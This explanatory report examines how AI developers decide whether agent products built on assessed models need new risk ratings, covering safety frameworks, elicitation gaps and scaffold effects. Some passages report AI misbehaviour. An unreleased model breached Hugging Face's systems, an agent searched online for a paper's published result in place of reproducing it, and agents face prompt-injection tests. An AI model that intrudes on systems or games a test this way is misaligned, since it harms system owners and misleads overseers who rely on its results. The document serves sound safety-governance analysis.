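# How AI developers classify the risk of agent products built on models they have already assessed

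## What an agent product adds to an assessed model

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for a small number of severe risks, chiefly whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. They use the results to rate the model, and the rating determines which safeguards the company's own published policy requires. The same companies also build agent products, in which a model opens web pages, runs programs, sends email and works through multi-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had to decide whether such a product needs its own risk determination or can be released under its underlying model's rating. The three companies have decided differently, and OpenAI's decisions have varied from product to product.

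### From an itinerary to a booking

A chatbot can plan a four-day trip to Lisbon. The model behind it is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that developers adjust during training until the network produces useful text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, divides that training into pre-training, which gives the network broad knowledge from enormous amounts of data, and post-training, which refines it for particular uses. The model uses what it learned in training about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary, and the traveller then checks the fares and makes the bookings. If the itinerary includes a hotel that closed years ago, no money is spent before the traveller tries to reserve a room.

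An agent product might connect the same model to a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) and the traveller's email account. The agent can then find the dates of a conference in the inbox, open several airline sites, write and run a short script to compare the fares, fill in the passenger form, pay, and send the itinerary to a colleague who is coming along. A mistake at any of these steps has immediate consequences, such as a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week.

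The model itself only produces output. Other software, which developers call the scaffold or sometimes the harness, turns that output into clicks, commands and messages and feeds the results back to the model. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind the company's browsing agent Operator, describes this cycle. The software adds a screenshot to the model's input. The model writes out its reasoning about the next step, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and then issues a click, a scroll or some typing, which the software performs with a virtual mouse and keyboard. The software then adds a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model determines that the task is complete or that user input is needed.

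The model and the scaffold can come from different parties. When Anthropic opened its "computer use" feature to outside programmers in October 2024, the software developer Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that programmers had to provide the computer themselves and send the model screenshots. Anthropic could test its model before release, but not every machine that a customer might connect to it.

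In discussions of agent ratings, the base model is the trained model on which a developer builds an agent product. (The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term more narrowly, for a network that has only gone through pre-training.) There is less agreement on what counts as an agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on guardrails for agents, notes the lack of a standard definition and defines an agent as a model that at each step either calls a tool or replies in text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, uses a stricter test. It requires autonomy, complex goals, interaction with an environment and some generality. In practice, this meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and being able to change things on a computer as well as read them. The booking agent easily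 meets both of these practical requirements, while the Lisbon chatbot meets neither.

### Tool access, browsing and autonomy

The booking agent differs from the chatbot in what it can act on, what information it can get while it works, and how long it works before anyone checks on it. These three things can vary independently. For example, a research agent may read hundreds of web pages without changing anything, because it only returns a report. A coding agent may edit files for hours without an internet connection.

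Tool access determines what an agent can do, and the limits on each tool matter as much as the list of tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a visual browser, a terminal, and connectors to outside data such as the user's Google Drive. At launch OpenAI restricted the terminal's network requests to downloads of images, certain datasets and related information, so a program running there could fetch a government spreadsheet but could not freely post data to a website. Similarly, an agent that can only see fares can do the traveller less harm than one that also has the credit card. Tool access also affects severe risks, because a terminal lets a model that could otherwise only describe how to exploit a flaw in a program run the attack, read the error message and try again.

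Browsing lets an agent look up information that the model didn't learn in training. Anthropic introduced computer use with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose built-in knowledge stopped at April 2024, about six months before its release, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. A browser removes that limit, which helps with tasks such as checking fares but makes the agent's ability harder to measure. If the answers to a test are online, the agent can look them up, and a score meant to measure reasoning measures searching instead. OpenAI describes this browsing contamination as an obstacle to assessing ChatGPT agent, which could always browse. Browsing also affected a comparison on factual questions. OpenAI let its model o3 browse when comparing it with the agent, and o3 scored better than in its own system card, which reported its performance without browsing.

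If a browsing agent finds test answers online, a problem known as contamination, its score can overstate what the model can do by itself. The product can still give a malicious user more help than the model alone would, because dangerous instructions are useful to that person whether the model worked them out or found them. Browsing also exposes the agent to prompt injection, since any page it opens may contain instructions planted by a stranger.

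Autonomy covers how long the agent works unchecked. Staufer and colleagues use a scale defined by the user's role, from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. They place ChatGPT agent at levels 2 to 4 and Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, at levels 4 to 5. A single chat window can cover most of the scale, with an ordinary conversation at level 1 and a long research task at levels 3 to 5. A user may therefore not realise which requests will lead the agent to act in the world.

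Much of this depends on product design. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as making a purchase or sending an email, and added a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops paying attention. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considered an underestimate. It asked in every case that involved completing a financial transaction. The agent would almost certainly ask the traveller before paying for the flight, but the traveller might not read the question properly.

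Agent products now work longer between checks. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), tasks in the agent mode of Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, tended to stop after a few minutes, whereas OpenAI presented ChatGPT Work, released in July 2026, as able to work on a project for hours. That September, OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots. According to the appendix on dots in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, often delegates to subordinate agents, and has a time budget that guides how long it keeps working.

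### New software or new weights

Dots are agent products of the kind people often call wrappers, in which a developer puts a scaffold around a finished model. OpenAI built them on GPT-6 Astra, which it had released and assessed earlier the same month, and added a new harness, tools and a time budget. Because the model stays the same, OpenAI could run it in both the dots harness and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, and compare the results. A large difference in behaviour would point to the harness or its settings.

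OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It said the product's model combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. OpenAI had also trained the model specifically to operate the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen, so its weights were not simply those of GPT-4o. By July 2025 OpenAI was reporting results for two versions of Operator, one based on GPT-4o and one on o3. In one set of prompt-injection tests, the GPT-4o version disregarded the irrelevant instructions in 82% of cases and the o3 version in 89%. A product's name therefore does not reliably identify which model was assessed. ChatGPT agent also involved new training. OpenAI called it a new agentic model in the same family as o3, which shows that it is related to an assessed model but not that the two are the same.

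Anthropic's computer use fits neither description neatly. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the feature together with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and presented working a computer from screenshots as a new capability of the model itself, so there was no separate agent model to rate. This arrangement has since become more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the general model, advertises computer use and browsing among the model's leading abilities. When the general model already has such skills, an agent product mostly adds permissions and running time.

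This difference matters because an inherited rating, one carried over from the base model without new tests, rests on different assumptions in each case. For a true wrapper, the developer assumes that the scaffold changes nothing the rating depends on. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for a closely related assumption, that an agent's behaviour can be inferred from the bare model's answers. This requires behaviour to stay constant even though the agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs, interacts differently with its surroundings and may process information differently internally. The paper describes the assumption as unsubstantiated, but also describes its own evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

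*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which agents complied with harmful requests more readily than the same models did as chatbots. These studies concern willingness, while the ratings mainly concern ability. A developer that measures ability on a helpful-only model, a version without safety refusals, has already removed most of the effect of willingness from its results. The studies therefore give more reason to doubt an agent's safeguards than to doubt whether it was placed on the correct side of a threshold. If the developer has also trained the model further for the product, it can keep the earlier rating only by assuming that the extra training created no dangerous ability, and it has little basis for that assumption without new tests.

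### From test to rating

The ratings come from frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers state which severe risks they test for and how they will respond to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve of them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

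An assessment under a framework starts with tests. Through a process called elicitation, the developer uses careful prompts, extra training and tools to try to draw out the most a model can do in an area such as biology. Developers therefore use scaffolds in the assessment well before anyone builds a product, and a weak scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI says its results are only a lower bound, because other scaffolding or longer runs could reveal more capability.

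The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an if-then commitment. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying a system at High, and also during development for a system at Critical, the next threshold up, according to passages reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own security and deployment standards, while Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels and sets alert thresholds for its early-warning tests. In 2025, several developers applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a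 new model had crossed a threshold.

The public learns about this mostly through the system card or model card, where a developer reports its tests and safeguards for a release. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 products they studied: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, they found no published internal safety results. A developer may have tested an agent without publishing a card, but outsiders then have only the base model's card and the developer's word that it still applies.

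A developer can let a new agent product keep the base model's rating, on the ground that nothing relevant has changed. It can test only the additions, such as whether a browser lets the model order laboratory supplies, and rely on the older results for the rest. It can put the whole agent, including its tools, through the framework's tests as though it were a new model. Or it can conclude that the product falls outside the framework and deal with its risks under other policies. The table lists the main products for which the three companies have faced this choice, by date of first release. Project Mariner is listed by the date it was first shown, because AI Agent Index's *Mariner* records it as open only to trusted testers.

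| Date | Agent product | Developer | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Computer use | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) |
| December 2024 | Project Mariner | Google | Gemini 2.0 |
| January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI | GPT-4o |
| February 2025 | Deep research | OpenAI | o3 (early version) |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| May 2025 | Codex | OpenAI | o3 |
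| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Model in the o3 family |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| September 2026 | Dots | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |

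## What the safety frameworks say about when an agent must be assessed

Whether a developer may apply a base model's rating to an agent product depends on what its framework commits it to assess and which changes require a new assessment. A developer can commit to assessing the trained model alone (model-level assessment) or the model together with its tools, permissions and surrounding software (system-level assessment). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all mix the two, testing models with tools attached, but they differ on which events require new tests.

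### OpenAI's list of covered deployments

OpenAI adopted a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, about a year before it released Operator. OpenAI (2023) promised to run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. It gave two examples, a major algorithmic breakthrough and a more than twofold increase in effective compute, which is a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power. Connecting a finished model to a browser is neither of these, although it could still fall under the general promise.

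Tools appeared in the beta's definitions of risk instead. A "tool-augmented model" could reach High in cybersecurity by finding and demonstrating valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human intervention. Autonomy was a separate risk category. A model that could only take single actions on request scored Low, while one that could reliably complete a chain of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a cloud server, scored Medium. In principle, an agent product could have scored higher than its base model simply because it was an agent, if OpenAI tested it separately.

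Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, ties new assessments to deployments and gives no compute figure. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A rule that required new assessments based on training effort would miss such improvements. The announcement also listed Operator and deep research among OpenAI's frontier model releases, alongside GPT-4o and o1.

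OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies when a release, whether new or updated, has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the risks involved. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on the protections for a deployment and how well they work. The test results go into a separate Capabilities Report. OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

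- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system that amounts to a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", even if only OpenAI's own staff use it;
- any "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features, that makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable";
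- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

An agent product can therefore qualify as an agentic system or as a changed deployment of its base model, and the criteria for the two differ. The criterion for agentic systems is how far the agent advances the frontier, though OpenAI does not specify there whether it means its own frontier or the industry's. An agent built on last year's model might gain a great deal from its tools and still be less capable than the newest chatbot, so it might not meet this criterion. The criterion for changed deployments is whether the earlier reports still describe the product, which could cover that agent if the earlier tests had left out the tools.

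The general condition narrows both. If the base model is below High, the agent needs new work only if it has a plausible chance of reaching High. If the base model is at High and has a Safeguards Report, the agent needs new work only if it might reach a further threshold or creates risks that the report does not address. Where coverage is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes the final decision.

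OpenAI can argue from its testing method that an agent product should inherit its base model's rating. The company tries to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so it tests with the most capable system settings, a helpful-only version and the best scaffolds available. If the base model was tested this way with a browser and a terminal, a later product with the same tools adds little that was not already tested. OpenAI's biology evaluations, for instance, already tested how well a system works directly with tools, such as by ordering precursor materials online. These results are only a lower bound on what a model can do, so the company also promises to revisit its evaluations as scaffolds improve.

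In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI removed autonomy from the rated categories. It kept self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, as a category with High and Critical thresholds. It moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to a list of research categories that have no thresholds. An agent's longer running time can now raise its rating only if it makes the agent more dangerous in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. Long-range autonomy still affects which safeguards OpenAI requires once a model reaches High, and this was at issue in the later dispute over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

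In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its upcoming model Astra seemed to be reaching Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, although the list of covered deployments comes from the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the revision is meant to better reflect future models' capabilities and "the environments in which they operate".

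By then OpenAI had already made its new monitoring system compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its model Sol. After 7 August it also required the system whenever Astra ran with tools. These rules govern safeguards, not when a product needs its own rating. But they apply automatically, whereas the 2025 list applies only once someone judges a change significant.

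OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds on 1 September, when it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the rating as an ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access", which describes a system as much as a model. Four weeks later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify this. Such a requirement would not cover an agent product that needed no new training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Version 2 still appears to be the latest published text of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which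 it wrote to meet European rules.

### Anthropic's move from a trigger to regular reports

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, set a more precise trigger. Anthropic would first make a preliminary check, then carry out a comprehensive assessment if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. A model counted as notably more capable if its results on automated tests in the risk areas corresponded to a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to estimate how much those methods added. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment even if neither condition held.

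Anthropic's policy required assessments of models, but it partly accounted for the systems built on them. Anthropic committed to considering what a realistic attacker could add to a model, including scaffolding. Scaffolding is also a way to elicit a model's capabilities, so improvements to it counted towards the six-month threshold for a new assessment even if the model's weights stayed the same.

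Anthropic adopted the six-month interval after a small breach of its original policy. That policy, from September 2023, had set an interval of three months, and Anthropic (2026) records that one round of evaluations finished three days late. The company thought the delay had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed elicitation. It also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities low. Such gaps are still awkward for an inherited rating, because the agent product may have a better scaffold than the one used in the tests.

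Anthropic lists no change to the trigger in the next two versions. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold into two levels. Version 2.2, two months later, narrowed the range of insiders that the company's stronger security standard had to protect against.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold for AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

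Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, under which it publishes Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. An agent product such as Claude Code runs on deployed models, so its risks belong in the report even if it has no rating of its own. But a report about models need not treat Claude Code's terminal access or hours of unattended work separately, so how well it covers those risks depends on how closely Anthropic examines each use. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board, may request external review of the reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, refined the company's approach to updates on individual models between regular reports.

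### Google's two conditions

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. An agent could therefore be far better than its base model at filling in forms without needing a new assessment, as long as form-filling had no bearing on the risks that Google tracks.

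Under a glossary added in version 3.1, Google treats two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Further training for browser use would therefore normally produce a new version of an assessed model, to which the two conditions apply. Google checks for material changes when a round of post-training ends. It considers the version's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its results on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of its risk tests. Google does not list tools or permissions among these characteristics, and an agent product built without further training has no round of post-training to trigger the check.

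Google tries to deal with agents earlier, when it assesses the base model. It adds scaffolding, extra computation and other aids to also assess "the capabilities of systems that will likely be produced with the model". Its Critical Capability Levels likewise refer to "frontier AI models or systems". The value of this system-level testing depends on how well Google foresees its products. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, which leaves some margin for improvements before the next assessment, and it may test more often if progress outpaces that margin. For a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, Google may skip the assessment if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

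Version 3.1 of Google's framework has no separate rule for a model integrated into an AI system. The closest passage is about AI research, where Google expects any acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Google uses this to argue against the most expensive security for the weights, since a thief would get only part of the system. The same reasoning would support testing the whole system before release, but Google does not draw that conclusion.

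Other developers' frameworks also treat autonomy mainly as an ability of the model. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 tracks advanced autonomy alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon's framework of the same month has a threshold for automating AI research, and Meta's has one for breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covers loss of control over its models.

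### Unchanged weights with a browser and a terminal

Suppose a developer assessed a model in March, found it below every threshold and released it as a chatbot. In May the developer wants to sell the same model, with no further training, as an agent with a browser and a terminal.

Under OpenAI's version 2, the browser and terminal are new features, so they change the deployment conditions. The company would have to decide whether the change was "significant" and whether the March reports were still reasonably applicable. It could fairly conclude that they were if it had tested the model in March with a good scaffold and a terminal. Reports based only on written cybersecurity questions would be of little use in judging what the model could do with a terminal. Even then, the framework would apply only if the agent had a plausible chance of reaching High. The agent might also qualify as an agentic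 system if it was a "substantial" advance on the frontier. The Safety Advisory Group would settle any doubt. Under the 2023 beta, the compute figure would not have applied, so OpenAI would have had to make a similar judgment about whether the tools made a "non-trivial" difference.

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not have required a comprehensive assessment in May. Only two months of elicitation would have accumulated, and rerunning the automated tests on the bare model would show no gain because the model had not changed. Rerunning them with the new tools might show a gain, so the result would depend on how Anthropic set up its preliminary check. By September, six months of elicitation would have accumulated, which would have required an assessment even if no one had judged the browser significant. Under version 3.0 and later versions, the agent's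 risks would belong in the next Risk Report, and Anthropic would have to decide whether they warranted an earlier update.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework most clearly supports letting the agent inherit the model's rating. The product contains no new frontier model, and there was no post-training run to prompt a check for changes. If Google did treat the agent as a later version of the model, it would still have to find the new abilities "meaningful" and believe that they could "materially undermine" its earlier reasoning. The safeguard is the March assessment, in which Google should have tried the scaffolds its product teams were likely to build. If nobody had expected the agent to have a terminal, Google might discover the gap through its monitoring after release, which can lead it to revise its risk assessments.

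### The case for and against company discretion

In all three frameworks, whether an agent must be assessed depends on adjectives and adverbs that the company interprets itself. Anthropic's experience is good evidence for allowing companies this discretion. Its three-month deadline put pressure on the quality of its tests. In the same period, it replaced some placeholder autonomy tasks with tests it considered stronger, and found that an ambiguity in its policy might have required it to amend the text first. It concluded that it needed more flexibility.

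Numbers also go out of date. OpenAI's 2023 figure for effective compute was clear, but it measured training, and some of the most important changes since then have come from tools and longer running times. A rule requiring full assessment for every new tool would cover a calendar connector on a weak model, and experts who spent a week on that would have less time for a system near a threshold. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place, which is plausible when many products share one model.

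The argument against discretion is that a developer that wants to release an agent quickly also decides whether the agent needs tests that could delay it. If it decides against them, outsiders may never find out. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", but the company also interprets that phrase, and a product outside the framework has no Capabilities Report to publish. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, calls the text better than its predecessor but "underspecified", and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is about how much assurance safeguards must provide. The scope clause has a similar weakness, because a company can comply with it whichever way it decides a close case.

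OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment, but it must first judge whether an agent could reach a threshold to know whether this requirement applies. The people making that judgment may have only the base model's results, which are less informative the more the agent relies on tools. Google partly avoids this problem by checking for material changes before it decides on a full assessment, but it checks after post-training, not when a product gains tools. Anthropic's 2024 policy limited the problem by letting its officer add assessments that the stated conditions did not require, and it gave the officer no power to waive required ones.

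Discretion is therefore harder to justify in deciding whether to run a first, low-effort test than in interpreting the results. OpenAI built its automated evaluations to keep up with frequent releases. Running them on every agent product, with the tools customers will get, would take far less effort than a full assessment and would give the Safety Advisory Group evidence about the agent itself.

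## How much tools, browsing and scaffolds change what a model can do

Testing every agent product with its own tools is worth the effort only if the tools add something that the base model's tests missed. Researchers have measured this by running the same model in different scaffolds, or with different amounts of compute, and comparing the scores. These experiments keep the model's weights the same, unlike OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT agent with o3. The differences in score range from zero to more than 40 percentage points.

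### The elicitation gap

Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model achieves in a test and what it could achieve with better tools, better prompts or more time. The gap matters for a risk rating when a threshold lies between those two levels of performance.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at hacking tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) might succeed in 30% with 50 million. If a capability threshold were set at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. This estimate assumes that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, as was roughly the case in AISI's tests. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings,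 so each adds about 5.4 points, and the model reaches 20% after about 2.8 doublings.

A developer that tested this model with 2 million tokens would record 5% and rate it below the 20% threshold. If it then sold an agent that could use 50 million tokens on a task, the agent would inherit that rating despite scoring about 30%. An early-warning line at 15% would not have caught the problem, because the recorded score was only 5%. A developer that had tested with 50 million tokens would have recorded 30% and applied the stronger safeguards from the start, so a product that reached 32% with a slightly better scaffold would need no new ones. Inheriting the rating would also be safe if the 50-million-token test had given only 12%, since the product would have to add another eight points to reach the threshold.

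Real thresholds describe an ability, and experts judge the scores against that description, so no developer faces quite such a clear cutoff. But an ordinary criminal could afford the missing computing. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 each on average and always less than $60.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024, agents with the best outside scaffolds beat the best model in a minimal scaffold by almost 40% on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less, the test had become too easy, or scaffold builders needed time to catch up with new models.

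### When the scaffold raises the score

CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the test's errors and ran 39 tasks with several combinations of model and scaffold. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. The confidence intervals are far apart even with so few tasks.

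Much of the difference came from behavior recorded in the logs. GPT-5.4 tried to read the answer off an image of a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, against 1% of Codex CLI runs. This worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time after the agent had abandoned the code. On one task, broken file links left the input folder empty. In CORE-Agent, the model searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, it diagnosed a crash, changed one setting and ran the program to the end. A developer that tested GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent and then released it in Codex would have underestimated the product's score by almost 44 points.

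*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps, with three attempts at each question. Starace registered his predictions in advance. The first scaffold was ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The second gave the model separate roles as planner, actor and rater, and the third had it write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the three roles.

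That 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software fault at Anthropic's end. If those runs are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. The ReAct version also had different tools, including a full browser where the others had web search, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the loop and the tools. This matters less for agent products than in a laboratory, because a product usually changes both at once.

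How much a scaffold changes a model's results seems to depend on the particular model and task, and a developer cannot assume that the gap will shrink as models get stronger. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, which would have made inherited ratings less of a worry with each generation. Among the three Claude models, this held on the easier questions once he removed the faulty runs, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of the three, gained the most. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points on the harder questions.

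A company's own scaffold may suit its models unusually well. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's agent software than in the benchmark's general scaffold, and suggests that Anthropic's training closely fits its tool definitions. If so, a developer that tests a model in a general scaffold but sells it in its own would probably understate what the product can do. However, the comparison covered only ten scenarios, and a larger test of the same model found no such advantage.

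### When it makes no difference, or lowers the score

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. Sceptics had objected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds must be worse than commercial ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Triframe is METR's scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step.

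Neither commercial product clearly outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate. The products may have been at a disadvantage because companies design them for users who check in occasionally. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. METR also used GPT-5 instead of the version that OpenAI had trained for Codex, and acknowledged that the specialised version might do better.

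For these two models, a developer that had tested with METR's scaffolds could reasonably have applied the result to a coding product. But those scaffolds already gave the models a loop and tools, so METR's finding doesn't justify applying a rating from a test without them.

Some scaffolds make a model perform worse. On the easier questions in Starace's experiment, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% when it had to write its plan first, 23 points below its score in its best scaffold. Opus 4.6 solved every CORE-Bench task in CORE-Agent, where GPT-5.4 had done so badly, but only 92.3% in Claude Code and 82.1% in OpenCode, another open-source scaffold. Reasoning settings differed between some of those runs, and the difference between CORE-Agent and Claude Code is within the margin of error. Still, no single scaffold was best for both companies' models. A product's interface can also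 lower performance, as Operator's reliance on a screen did in some of OpenAI's tests.

An agent product's low score is weak evidence about the underlying model. If outside programmers can access the same model another way, they can replace the product's poor scaffold. The product itself might deserve a lower risk rating, but its score is no reason to lower the base model's rating.

Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues tested the model in three scaffolds, and it solved every task in at least one of them. An attacker can try several scaffolds and needs only one to work, so for severe risks this combined result is more relevant than the average from any single scaffold.

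Testing a model with a single scaffold may be least informative for web browsing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, where values near 1 mean close agreement. The value was 0.852 on the original hard version of CORE-Bench and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a browsing test. The browsing estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577), but even the top of that range is only modest agreement. Contamination from browsing can distort the scores further.

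A developer that runs a dozen tasks on a new agent and sees a small difference learns little about whether the model's old risk rating still fits, because scores on so few tasks can change even when nothing else does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested several scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and found that the choice of scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. Repeating one Claude Sonnet run with the same setup changed the score by 0.133, or two tasks.

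### More computing on the same weights

An agent product can also gain ability by working for longer, without any new tool. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) kept one simple scaffold and raised the token budget far above the levels in most published tests. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task, and let the models submit revised answers. In half the attempts, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right.

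| Benchmark | Subject | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
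| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

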